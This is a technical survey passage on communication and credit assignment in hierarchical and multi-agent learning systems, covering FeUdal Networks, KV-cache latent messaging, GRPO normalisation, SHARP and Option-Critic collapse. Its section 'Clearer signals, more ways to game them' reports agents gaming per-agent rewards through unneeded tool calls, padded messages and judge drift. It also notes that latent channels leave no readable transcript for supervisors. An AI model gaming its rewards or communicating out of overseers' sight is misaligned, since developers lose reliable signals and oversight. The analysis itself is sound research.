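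One test was a riddle in which a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room each day. The room contains only a light switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner can flip the switch and can also announce that everyone has now visited the room. A correct announcement earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. With four prisoners and a limit of ten days, the formula in the study gives each prisoner 4^88,572 possible strategies.

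With three prisoners, all versions of DIAL and RIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 rounds, and DIAL with shared weights was the fastest. Foerster and colleagues could read its protocol by fitting a decision tree to 1,000 rounds. After the second day, a visitor could tell from the switch position whether one or two prisoners had been there before. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights was clearly best, but DIAL with separate weights did no better than RIAL with shared ones. Sharing weights therefore mattered about as much as the gradient in this task.

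The gradient made a larger difference in a game with handwritten digits. Two agents each saw one digit and had to guess the other's after five steps, sending one bit per step. The last bit arrived too late to use, which left four bits, enough for 16 codes. DIAL learned a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

Foerster and colleagues explain RIAL's difficulty with a simplified game in which the reward is +1 or −1, depending on a bit that the sender sees, a bit that the receiver sees and the receiver's action. Until the receiver starts to use the message, the average reward is zero whatever the sender transmits, so the sender has no evidence that one message is better than another. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did in each attempt, so positive and negative cases no longer cancel and the sender can start learning.

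DIAL's evidence comes from small networks and messages of a few bits, and later work has kept to similar problems. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (2023) compares several ways to make DIAL's messages discrete, using tasks in which agents only have to share part of what they observe, so each agent can have a small, separate network for communication. The study warns that this separation may not work when agents have to communicate about strategy, and an upper agent that sends plans has to do that.

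### FeUdal Networks: blocking the gradient to keep goals meaningful

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) built a system in which an upper agent (the "manager") sets goals, in the form of vectors, for a lower agent (the "worker") that picks the buttons to press in a video game. Gradients could have flowed through the whole system, but the researchers blocked them between the layers.

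In the standard approach, the upper agent would learn from gradients that pass back through the lower agent's actions. Vezhnevets and colleagues reject this because it would "deprive Manager's goals *g* of any semantic meaning" and leave them as internal variables of one large network. The loss would leave the goals' meaning open, just as it allows both *w* = 1 and *w* = −1 in the two-layer example. To prevent this, they tie each goal to something the system can measure.

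The upper agent describes the game's current situation as a vector *s*. Its goal *g* is a direction in which *s* should change over the next ten steps. The system measures how well the actual change matches the goal by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For example, if *s* changes by (3, 4) and the goal is (1, 0), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6.

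The upper agent's update multiplies the gradient of this cosine by its advantage. Training therefore turns the goal towards the direction in which the situation changed if the game goes better than expected, and away from it if the game goes worse. The update holds the description fixed, because the upper agent could otherwise make its goals match events by altering the description.

In FeUdal Networks, the lower agent learns from the game's reward plus α times a reward for moving in the directions given by its goals. Dayan and Hinton's feudal system, by contrast, hid the overall reward from the lower levels. The lower agent in FeUdal Networks adds up its last ten goals, passes the sum through a linear map without a constant term, and uses the result to weight its possible actions. Such a map can't produce the same non-zero output for every goal, so the goals always affect the choice of action.

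This design determines the sign of a message relative to the description. In the example, a goal of (−1, 0) would have scored −0.6, so the two codes are no longer equally good. But the upper agent also learns the description, and if training had reversed both the description and the goals, every cosine would be the same. The goals therefore have a stable meaning within one trained system, though a person still has to find out what each direction stands for.

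Vezhnevets and colleagues did this for the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with rare rewards. For each goal, they found the later moment that best matched its direction. The matches clustered at useful waypoints, including the ladder and the key. The system solved the room in fewer than 200 million training steps, while a network without layers needed more than 300 million. However, the network without layers did best on two other games, *Seaquest* and *Breakout*.

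The study also compared the full design with several altered versions. One had the same architecture but trained the upper agent with the lower agent's gradients and gave no reward for following goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues call its performance "significantly inferior". A strictly feudal version, in which the lower agent learned only from following goals, came second to the full design. This supports combining a shared reward for the result with a local reward for carrying out instructions.

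The comparison gives weaker support to the stated reason for blocking the gradient. The version that scored lower both let the gradient through and removed the reward for following goals, so either change could have caused the drop. The comparison also measured game scores, not whether the goals had lost their meaning.

### Passing a model's internal state

Language models produce another kind of vector that agents can exchange. A language model processes text through a stack of blocks, each of which computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When the model produces its next token, each block compares a query vector with its stored keys and averages the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. The model stores these keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again.

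A receiving agent can place the sender's cache in front of its own and continue as if it had processed the sender's input itself. A text message gives the receiver only the words and loses the sender's internal state, as *KVMARK* (2026) notes. Sharing caches works only if they are compatible, so *Agent Primitives* (2026) limits its experiments to agents that run on the same model.

Zou and colleagues use such caches in LatentMAS, a system that needs no training. Each agent feeds its last internal vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a word, for up to 80 steps. It then passes its cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text. They report that LatentMAS answers about four times faster than teams that exchange text and generates 71% to 84% fewer tokens. Its accuracy gain over those teams is smaller, averaging 2.8% across nine tests when the agents work in sequence.

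Other systems add training. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, connect different language models with small networks that translate one model's vectors into another's. They freeze the language models and train only the small networks on the final answer, with gradients that run back through the whole team. They also prove, under stated assumptions, that almost no gradient would pass through text when the models give their chosen words probabilities close to 1, because a small change in a model's internal state then hardly changes those probabilities. At a probability of 0.5, the slope of the function that produces the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but at 0.99 it is only 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01.

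They claim an average accuracy gain of 8.3% over the systems they compared against. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, puts the gain at a few percentage points and warns that training can become unstable when gradients pass through several models.

Training can also combine reinforcement learning with a gradient that passes through the messages. In *LatentMem* (2026), a trainable module turns records of earlier attempts into latent memories for a team of frozen agents. A variant of GRPO scores the agents' results, and the gradient flows back through the agents and the memories into the module.

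### How DiffMAS trains the messages

In *Learning to Communicate* (April 2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues set out to train key-value caches as messages. Their system, DiffMAS, has four agents working in a chain: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. All four receive the original question and run on the same frozen model, and training adjusts only a small adapter.

The planner runs a fixed number of latent steps and stores the resulting keys and values in a shared cache. The critic reads the cache and appends its own keys and values, and then the refiner does the same. The solver reads the whole cache and writes the answer as text. Training on worked solutions lowers the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the solver assigns to the correct text. No agent before the solver samples a word, so the gradient of this loss can in principle reach the planner.

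Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to append to the cache instead of overwriting it. Suppose that each of *K* agents received a fixed-size vector, replaced it with a new one and passed that on. The gradient would have to travel back through every later agent. If each passage leaves at most a fraction ρ of it, where ρ is less than 1, then

(gradient at agent *j*) ≤ ρ^(*K*−*j*) × (gradient at agent *K*).

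With four agents and ρ = 0.5, the planner's gradient would be at most 0.5³ = 0.125 of the solver's. With ten agents it would be at most 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. In DiffMAS, the solver reads the planner's part of the cache directly, so appending adds no factor that shrinks as the chain gets longer.

This result is weaker than it may seem, because Yu and colleagues assume that ρ is less than 1 and do not measure it. If ρ were 0.9, the planner in a chain of four could still receive up to 73% of the solver's gradient, which would hardly justify a new design. For the appended cache, they show only that the gradient for one part can't exceed the gradient for the whole. This sets no minimum, so the planner's gradient could still be close to zero if the solver attended only weakly to the planner's part.

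### Where the gains of DiffMAS come from

The most striking result is on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, solves 15 of them (50.0%) alone and 23 (76.7%) as a DiffMAS team. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 3 to 50 percentage points, so a real improvement is likely but its size is very uncertain.

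It is less clear that the messages caused the improvement. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same data and let the agents exchange ordinary text. Their results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, are:

| Test | Single agent | Text team, untrained | LatentMAS, untrained | Text team, fine-tuned | DiffMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
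| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 46.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions) | 39.9 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| OpenBookQA (1,000 science questions) | 83.6 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 | 85.8 |

On AIME 2024 the fine-tuned text team matches DiffMAS, so fine-tuning can account for the whole gain there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the other three tests, where DiffMAS is ahead. It leads by two problems on AIME 2025 and by 13 questions on GPQA-Diamond, but both leads could be chance. The OpenBookQA lead is less likely to be chance, but it arises partly because fine-tuning made the text team worse, and DiffMAS only equals LatentMAS, which had no training. The comparison also changes the training data along with the form of communication, because the text team learned from single-agent examples while DiffMAS trained on the work of the whole team.

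Yu and colleagues also replaced some of the upstream messages with zeros. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 70.0% (21 of 30 problems) whether they removed the planner's and critic's messages together, the critic's alone or the refiner's alone. They take the similar losses as a sign that the solver can use every agent's contribution. But each loss is only two problems, and no version removed all the messages. The solver also sees the full question and is instructed to ignore latent information that doesn't help.

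The number of latent steps per agent mattered more, though without a clear pattern. Accuracy was 76.7% with 10 steps, 63.3% with 40, 73.3% with 100 and 63.3% with 200. The reported result is the highest of these accuracies, all measured on the same 30 problems.

The main table includes one other system with trained latent messages, Cache-to-Cache (C2C), which scores 0% on both AIME tests. This is weak evidence about trained messages in general, because C2C was trained on general instruction data, and Yu and colleagues attribute its low scores to this mismatch. The model solves half the problems without the channel, so attaching it probably stopped the model from working properly.

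The description of the method is also inconsistent. According to the text, gradients pass through all the agents, so the upstream agents learn what to send and the solver learns to interpret it. But according to the caption of the main diagram, the upstream agents build the cache without gradient updates, and training updates only the final agent's adapter. In the two-layer example, training would change both *w* and *v* under the first description, but only *v* under the second. Accuracy alone can't settle which is correct, because even with *w* fixed at 0.5, the lower agent can reach the right output by raising *v* to 4. If the caption is right, DiffMAS shows that a receiver can learn to read messages from senders that don't adapt to it, which is useful but isn't joint training.

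### When a latent message is worth its cost

A better score does not show that the receiver got any information from a latent message. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the receiver in LatentMAS a cache from a different question. On standard tests with Qwen3 models, they estimated that this changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points. The receiver could see the question and solve it without help, much like the solver in DiffMAS.

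The result was very different when only the sender saw facts that the receiver needed. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the matching cache, but only about 11% of them with a cache from another example. This was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because the model often used the other example's facts. Other channels transferred much less information under the same conditions. With KVComm, which passes on the caches of only some blocks, accuracy was about nine points higher with the matching cache than with a mismatched one. The released version of C2C showed no detectable transfer of the sender's facts.

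Latent messages are therefore most promising where one agent has information that another needs. In the river example, the searcher has read web pages that the planner has not, but its useful findings are two flow figures and their sources, which fit easily into a sentence. A cache could help more if the planner needed to examine many passages and a summary would leave out details that later mattered.

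In either case, agents that exchange caches need compatible models or a trained translator, and they leave no transcript that a supervisor could read. Text is the better default for a layered system, and a latent channel is worth using only when its speed matters or when text loses information that the receiver needs. Before adopting a latent channel, developers should compare a team that uses it with a text team that had the same training, and check that the receiver does worse when it is given the wrong message.

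## Dividing credit between the layers

Agents that exchange text learn from scores, so developers have to decide what score each agent should get. The simplest choice is a broadcast reward, which gives every agent, and every token it wrote, the same final score.

### What a broadcast reward reinforces

Suppose the searcher misplaces a decimal point and reports that the Loire carries 8,500 cubic metres of water per second, about ten times the true figure. The planner notices that this would make the Loire far bigger than the Rhine and asks again. The second report is correct, and so is the final answer. In a group of four attempts with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, every token in this attempt gets an advantage of +1. Training therefore makes both the planner's check and the searcher's error more likely. In a failed attempt, the same rule penalises accurate reports along with whatever caused the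 failure.

These misplaced rewards partly cancel out over many attempts. In an invented example, the searcher errs in 30% of attempts. The team succeeds 90% of the time after a correct report and 60% after an error, because the planner often repairs it. The overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Before any division by the standard deviation, an attempt with an error has an average advantage of 0.60 − 0.81 = −0.21, and an attempt with a correct report has one of +0.09. Training therefore discourages errors on average, although it reinforces six out of every ten.

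The advantage of a searcher's error also depends on how often the planner repairs such errors. If the planner learns to repair 85% of them, the success rate rises to 0.885 and the average advantage of an error shrinks to −0.035. The searcher then receives only a weak training signal to become more accurate, because its errors hardly affect the result.

### Why the signal weakens in long runs

A longer run contains more decisions that can change the result, so the final reward is weaker evidence about any one of them. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, a language model may write 500 to 30,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem, while an agent that uses tools often takes 10 to 100 turns and produces 100,000 tokens or more. GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as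 dozens of sensible actions after it.

This is a qualitative argument, and nobody has proved a general rate at which the signal weakens. Zhang estimates that the ratio of signal to noise for each action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. The estimate depends on how the decisions combine. If 100 decisions each shift the final score by an independent amount of similar size, then for any one of them, the other 99 add noise with 99 times the variance of its effect, or about ten times the standard deviation. But if a single decision settles the result, adding irrelevant steps doesn't reduce its effect on the reward. In the earlier survey of agent teams, Zhang declines to give a rate because it would depend on the structure of the noise in each task.

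According to Zhang, academic teams mostly train on runs of 10 to 100 steps, while Kimi reports up to 1,500 for K2.5. A method that divides credit well in the academic experiments may do worse on the longer runs of a real product.

### Separate normalisation for each agent

The cheapest remedy changes only the arithmetic of GRPO. In a team, developers can calculate its mean and standard deviation from all the agents' rewards together or for each agent separately. *Dr. MAS* (2026) uses separate values:

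advantage of agent *k* in attempt *i* = (*R*ᵢ − μₖ) ÷ σₖ,

where *R*ᵢ is the reward for the attempt, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards that agent *k* received.

Agents' average rewards can differ even when they share one reward, because they don't all take part in every attempt. In a hypothetical group of eight attempts, the planner answers four times alone, always correctly. In the other four it calls the searcher, and only one of these succeeds. This gives eight records for the planner and four for the searcher, with a joint mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under joint normalisation, the searcher gets one advantage of +1 and three of −1. Their average is −0.5, so training mostly makes the searcher's outputs less likely, perhaps only because the planner called it when an attempt was already going badly. Normalising the searcher's rewards separately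 uses its own mean of 0.25 and standard deviation of 0.43. Its advantages are then +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, which average zero.

In theory, a badly placed baseline makes individual updates noisier without changing the average update. The experiments in *Dr. MAS* fit this account. Training with a joint mean and deviation was unstable and improved slowly. Computing either one separately for each agent made the training curves smoother, and computing both separately gave the most stable training and the best final performance. When all agents shared one Qwen3-8B model, the method also beat its rival Stronger-MAS on three sets of competition mathematics problems, including by 54.8% to 50.0% on AIME 2024. That comparison is between two complete training methods, so it is weaker evidence about normalisation than the experiment that varied normalisation alone.

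Separate normalisation is a sensible default because it needs no extra attempts, but it does not identify which layer made a mistake. Whenever the planner corrects the searcher's misplaced decimal point, the searcher still receives a positive advantage.

### Separate advantages for subgoals and actions

A planner's decision affects many later steps, while a single action mainly affects the step it serves. HiPER, in which Peng and colleagues train one model to write both subgoals and actions, therefore scores subgoals and actions over different spans. It uses a value network, trained to predict the final reward from the current situation, to make two predictions. V_high(*s*) is the expected reward when the model is about to choose a new subgoal in situation *s*, and V_low(*s*, *g*) is the expected reward when it is already pursuing subgoal *g*.

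In the simplest version, without discounting and with no reward before the end, the advantage of an action is

V_high(situation when the subgoal ends) − V_low(situation before the action, subgoal).

For the last subgoal, the actual final reward replaces the first term. The advantage of choosing a subgoal starts from

V_high(situation when the subgoal ends) − V_high(situation when it began),

and the method adds the same difference for each later subgoal, usually with decreasing weight.

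One of the household tasks is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet. Using invented values, suppose the model predicts a 60% chance of success once it has chosen the subgoal "find the cup", and 75% once it is holding the cup. The first action under this subgoal gets an advantage of 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, even if the model later puts the cup in the wrong place and fails. With a broadcast reward and an average success rate of 50%, the same action would get 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

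A third advantage covers the decision to keep or drop a subgoal:

(*q* − β) × [V_high(*s*) − V_low(*s*, old subgoal)],

where *q* is 1 if the model switches and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the probability it gave to switching. If a new subgoal would raise the chance of success by 0.10 and β was 0.4, switching earns +0.06 and keeping earns −0.04.

Peng and colleagues prove that these advantages give the correct average gradient if the value predictions are exact and the method uses full returns. Under similar assumptions, the action advantages vary no more than those of an ordinary single-level method. In practice, value networks make errors, and Zhang notes that these networks are notoriously hard to train on long texts.

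The results also depend on the prompt, because HiPER asks the model to write its subgoals down. Peng and colleagues separated this effect by giving the same prompt to other training methods. The success rates below, in percent, are for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and a model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Training method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with written subgoals |
|---|---|---|
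| PPO, with one value network and one level | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO, which also compares steps taken from the same situation | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

HiPER scores 27.1 points higher than ordinary PPO, but PPO gains 13.1 points just from using HiPER's prompt. The remaining 14.0 points are a better measure of what the separate advantages contribute. HiPER leads GiGPO with the same prompt by only 4.2 points over three training runs each, which could be chance. On tasks that require two objects, GiGPO with this prompt scores slightly higher than HiPER (92.9% against 91.3%).

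HiPER needs no extra attempts, and a single network makes both of its predictions, so it uses little more compute than PPO. It uses more than GRPO, which has no value network. HiPER trains a single model that already has the current situation and subgoal in its context, so applying it to a planner and a searcher with separate contexts would require a value network that takes both contexts as input.

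### What would have happened otherwise

Another way to find an agent's contribution is to ask how the result would have changed if that agent alone had acted differently. COMA, a method from 2018 that predates teams of language models, builds this question into the baseline. As Zhang summarises it, an agent's advantage is the team's return minus the return averaged over that agent's possible actions:

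advantage = *Q*(all actions) − Σ π(*u*′) × *Q*(the others' actions, *u*′).

Here *Q* is the expected result of a combination of actions, π(*u*′) is the probability that the agent would choose action *u*′, and the sum covers all the agent's possible actions. During training, a central value network that takes every agent's action as input supplies *Q*.

In the earlier example with invented success rates, broad questions succeeded 42% of the time with a searcher that usually skimmed. This average is the searcher's baseline when the planner asks a broad question. Subtracting the baseline gives skimming, which succeeds 30% of the time, an advantage of −0.12, and full reading, which succeeds 90% of the time, an advantage of +0.48. The success rates and the baseline are all for broad questions, so the searcher isn't rewarded or penalised for the planner's choice.

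The sum is easy to calculate for an agent with a few possible actions. A language model can write an astronomical number of different messages, so later methods compare the actual message with a small sample. C3 (2026), as Zhang describes it, generates substitutes for one message and estimates how the result would change:

credit of message *m* = expected reward with *m* − average expected reward with the substitutes.

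Estimating the counterfactual credit of each message could isolate the one that mattered most. One warning that a plan won't work may save a run of 1,500 steps, yet a broadcast reward gives it no more credit than a routine status report. Of the 84 works Zhang tagged up to May 2026, C3 was the only one that explicitly estimated this credit for individual messages.

The computation required grows quickly. With 20 messages in an attempt and four substitutes for each, a trainer would have to complete and score 80 alternative versions, or 640 for a group of eight attempts. The computation grows even faster if later messages must be rewritten to fit each substitute.

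A fair comparison also needs a common starting point. Zhang shows that the average difference between two branches correctly measures a message's effect if both start from the same restored state, follow the same rules and are scored the same way. Copying the conversation back into the model may not restore that state, because a web page may have changed or a tool may hold information that the conversation doesn't show. The measured effect also depends on what replaces the message. A useful report may receive high credit when compared with a blank message and almost none when compared with another competent report.

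### Shapley values

Measuring each agent's contribution by changing one agent at a time can count the same gain twice when agents depend on each other. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by adding the agents to the team one by one in every possible order. An agent's value is the average improvement in the team's performance when it joins, taken over all the orders.

Suppose the team's success rate is 0.2 when neither agent is trained, 0.5 when only the planner is, 0.4 when only the searcher is, and 0.9 when both are.

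| Order of training | Planner's gain | Searcher's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, then searcher | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Searcher, then planner | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.7, the total gain from 0.2 to 0.9. If we instead measure credit by removing one agent's training at a time, the planner gets 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the searcher gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.9. The extra 0.2 is the part of the improvement that appears only when both are trained. Removal counts it in full for each agent, while the Shapley value splits it equally.

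For *n* agents, the Shapley value of agent *m* is

φₘ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *m*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every set *S* of agents that excludes *m*, |*S*| is the number of agents in the set, and *v* is the result that a set achieves. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the agents in which exactly those in *S* come before *m*. As Zhang notes, the Shapley value is the only rule of its kind that makes credits add up to the total, treats equal contributors equally and gives nothing to an agent that never makes a difference. It also requires a result for every possible combination of agents, which means 4 combinations for two agents, 1,024 for ten and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, and each may need several runs.

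### How SHARP approximates them

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which applies a simplified form of this idea to a planner and lower agents that search the web or run code. One Qwen3-8B model plays every role. An agent's reward is

0.9 × final result + 0.9 × individual credit + 0.1 × validity of its tool calls.

The final result is 1 or 0 and goes to every agent. For a lower agent *m*, the individual credit is

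credit of *m* = (result of the attempt) − (result with *m*'s contribution masked).

In one example, the planner asks a lower agent what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. The agent reports 92%, and the planner answers correctly. With the report masked, the planner relies on its own knowledge and answers 85%, which is wrong. The lower agent's credit is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. The credit would have been 0 if both answers had been right, and −1 if only the masked attempt had been right.

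SHARP never removes the planner, because there would be no attempt without it. The planner receives a constant times the average of its lower agents' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The method then normalises each agent's total reward separately, as *Dr. MAS* does.

SHARP replaces the average over all orders in which agents could join with a single removal from the full team. This saves a great deal of computation, but the credits no longer add up to the total. It also gives too little credit for duplicated work. If two searchers find the same decisive fact, masking either one leaves the answer correct, so both get zero. Their Shapley values would be one half each, because the credit goes to whichever joins first, and each does so in half of the orders.

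The main test of the credit terms used MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. With broadcast and tool rewards but no individual credit, accuracy was 47.00%. It rose to 47.60% when only the planner received individual credit, to 48.00% when only the lower agents did, and to 50.76% with both. *Who Deserves the Reward?* takes this as evidence that the two forms of credit reinforce each other, since the combined gain of 3.76 points is larger than the sum of the separate gains, 1.60 points.

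The test set has only 200 questions, however, so the combined gain is seven or eight questions and the planner's separate gain is about one. Differences this small can easily arise by chance. On average over four sets of questions, SHARP scored 32.56% and MATPO, a similar team trained with a broadcast reward, scored 30.81%. This 1.75-point lead is a better guide to the value of individual credit than the headline improvement of 14.05%, which is a relative gain over several multi-agent systems, including an untrained one.

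Calculating credits for every lower agent raised the training time per batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used slightly fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. Developers can shorten training by calculating credits for only some of the lower agents.

The credits also indicate how the lower agents affected the answers. SHARP raised the share of helpful calls from 11.03% to 12.96% and reduced the share of harmful ones from 5.48% to 4.40%. By this measure, about 83% of calls still made no difference. Some of those calls may have been useless, but others may have duplicated essential work.

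The credits are only as accurate as the score they rely on. In one example, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A lower agent, the searcher, accurately reported that formal parties did not yet exist. The study classifies this agent as harmful because the planner's answer was scored as correct only when the planner did not have the report. Training on such credits would teach the searcher to leave out the correction.

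### Crediting the decision to delegate

None of these calculations shows whether the planner should have created a lower agent in the first place. The value of that decision is

(expected reward if it creates the agent) − (expected reward if it doesn't),

with everything before the decision held the same. If the planner always creates a searcher and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, the record contains only the first term. Without the searcher, the planner might have succeeded 85% of the time or 40%. More runs of the same kind would measure the 80% more precisely without narrowing down the other figure at all.

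Comparing runs with and without delegation can still mislead if the planner's decision to delegate depends on the question. In another invented case, the planner creates a searcher only for hard questions and succeeds on 60% of them. It answers easy questions alone and succeeds on 90%. If it would have solved only 40% of the hard questions alone, delegation raises its success rate on them by 20 points, even though the comparison makes delegation appear to lower success by 30 points.

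A trainer could compare questions of equal difficulty if the record shows how hard each one was. Zhang proves that without this information, even the sign of the credit may be impossible to determine. Suppose half of all questions are hard, the planner delegates exactly those, every attempt succeeds, and the record doesn't show which questions were hard. Two different cases would produce this same record. In one, the hard questions would have failed without delegation and the easy ones would have succeeded with it, so delegation improves the success rate by 0.5 on average. In the other, the hard questions would have succeeded anyway and the easy ones would have failed if delegated to a searcher, so the average effect is −0.5.

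SHARP's masking doesn't solve this problem, because it removes the report after the planner has requested it. In the masked version of the 1931 question, the planner's reasoning refers to the missing tool response. A planner that had never delegated might have used that step to work out the answer or call another tool. Masking therefore measures the value of the report, which may differ from the value of delegating.

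The direct way to measure the value of delegation is to have the planner sometimes proceed without a lower agent from the same starting point, and compare the results. This takes many runs if the difference is small. A trainer needs about 290 independent runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 70%. Kimi's bonus for creating lower agents avoids these extra runs, but it encourages delegation without measuring its value. Zhang found no method that estimates what would have happened if the planner hadn't delegated. The Shapley value is not an easy substitute, because its usual form assumes a fixed set of agents and the planner's decision changes that set.

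### Clearer signals, more ways to game them

Giving an agent its own reward links its learning more directly to its actions, but it also gives the agent a target other than the final result. Zhang lists several ways this goes wrong. Agents rewarded for successful tool calls make unnecessary ones. When a judge scores each message separately, agents write longer ones. If the judge is a language model from the same family as the agents, both can drift in the same direction until the score is no longer informative.

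Small details of the formula determine whether such gaming raises the reward. The text of *Who Deserves the Reward?* defines the tool reward as the average validity of an agent's calls, so adding more valid calls doesn't raise a perfect score. The pseudocode in the appendix sums the scores without dividing by the number of calls, which would reward every extra call. Summing scores for reasoning steps creates the same problem. Three sound steps rated 0.8 each total 2.4, while five safe but empty steps rated 0.9 each and one serious error rated 0.1 total 4.6. PURE, a 2025 method that Zhang reviews, uses the lowest score instead of the sum, which gives the sound solution 0.8 and the padded one 0.1.

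Counterfactual credit is harder to game than a separate rating because it depends on the final result. If nothing a searcher writes can affect the masked attempt, the searcher can increase its credit only by improving the real attempt. SHARP's planner, however, receives individual credit only when the answer would have failed without a lower agent, so this credit could in principle reward the planner for depending on delegation.

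Combining several kinds of credit can also count the same success twice. If one term rewards a useful report and another rewards the planner for requesting it, the double reward may draw training towards that part of the task. Zhang found no published method that divides a team's reward exactly among all the levels at which credit can apply, and every weighting in the collection had been set by hand. Developers can test a weighting by increasing the local terms and measuring the final result on new tasks. If the local scores rise but the final result doesn't improve, the extra reward is teaching the agents to pursue the scores themselves.

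## Detecting layers that have stopped contributing

A team's final result can improve while one of its layers stops contributing. The shared loss measures only the result, so it doesn't preserve the division of labour between layers. Suppose the planner in the river example has learned to answer 90% of the training questions from memory, whatever the searcher reports. A careful report and a blank one then have the same average advantage, 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, and the reward no longer favours careful searching. Small side effects of the training rule, such as extra weight for short attempts, can then determine what the searcher does. As the searcher's reports become careless, the planner learns to ignore them, which makes the decline worse. The reward stays high until users ask about rivers that the planner has not memorised.

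### How sub-policies collapse in Option-Critic

Researchers met this problem long before they built teams of language models. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes a system in which an upper agent chooses among several sub-policies, called options. The chosen sub-policy acts until its own stopping rule ends its turn, then the upper agent chooses again. Training adjusts both the sub-policies and their stopping rules to maximize a single objective, the expected total reward. The designer sets the number of sub-policies but gives them no subgoals or rewards of their own.

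In a small maze of four connected rooms, this produced a sensible division of labour. Sub-policies tended to stop near the doorways, and when the goal moved, the system recovered faster than agents without sub-policies.

The stopping rule gives a probability of stopping in each situation. Training lowers that probability when the following advantage is positive and raises it when the advantage is negative:

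A(*s*, *o*) = Q(*s*, *o*) − V(*s*).

Here Q(*s*, *o*) is the expected future reward if sub-policy *o* continues from situation *s*, and V(*s*) is the expected future reward if the upper agent chooses again. For example, with invented values of 0.78 for continuing and 0.80 for choosing again, the advantage is −0.02 and stopping becomes more likely. In versions where V assumes the best available choice, the advantage can never be positive because no sub-policy is worth more than the best one, so training can shorten turns but not lengthen them.

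When Bacon and colleagues applied the system to Atari games, the sub-policies' turns became shorter over time. The researchers had expected this because a flat policy can already be optimal in theory. Once every turn lasts a single step, the upper agent makes a new decision at each step and the sub-policies no longer carry out sequences of actions.

The hierarchy can also collapse when one sub-policy takes over the whole task. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this to the same stopping rule, which suppresses sub-policies that look worse early on, before the system has explored what they can do. Either kind of collapse leaves the system equivalent to reinforcement learning without layers, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out.

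### Charging a cost for switching

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding a margin of 0.01 to the advantage. In the invented example, a sub-policy worth 0.795 would then have an advantage of +0.005 instead of −0.005, so training would lengthen its turns.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, derive such a margin from a cost η that the agent pays whenever a sub-policy stops. If a sub-policy continues with probability κ at each step, it costs on average

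(1 − γκ) × η

per step, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards and costs count slightly less. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.02, a sub-policy that always stops after one step costs 0.02 per step, while one that continues with probability 0.9 costs about 0.002.

In their experiments on four Atari games, the sub-policies' probability of stopping rose quickly to 100% without this cost. With it, the sub-policies in *Amidar*, a game played on a grid of paths, lasted much longer and stopped mainly at intersections. One setting with η = 0.02 raised the final score in all four games, including from 2,625 to 20,100 in *Hero*. But some of the nine settings did worse than having no cost, and one cut the *Breakout* score from 395 to 182. The same cost also has less effect in games with larger rewards, so developers have to tune it.

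A switching cost can also make turns too long. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, compared several rules in the four-room maze, with ten training runs for each:

| Cost of stopping | Average length of a turn (steps) | Average path to the goal (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Smaller for longer turns | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Learned from the value gap | 3.0 | 19.1 |

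The value gap is how much more the current sub-policy is worth than the best alternative, or zero if it is worth no more. Ammoura and colleagues had to train the cost separately to match this gap, because a cost can only reduce the agent's return, and training it to maximise that return would have driven it to zero. Long turns are also poor evidence of a useful layer, since the longest turns in the comparison came with the longest paths.

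### Testing what the sub-policies contributed

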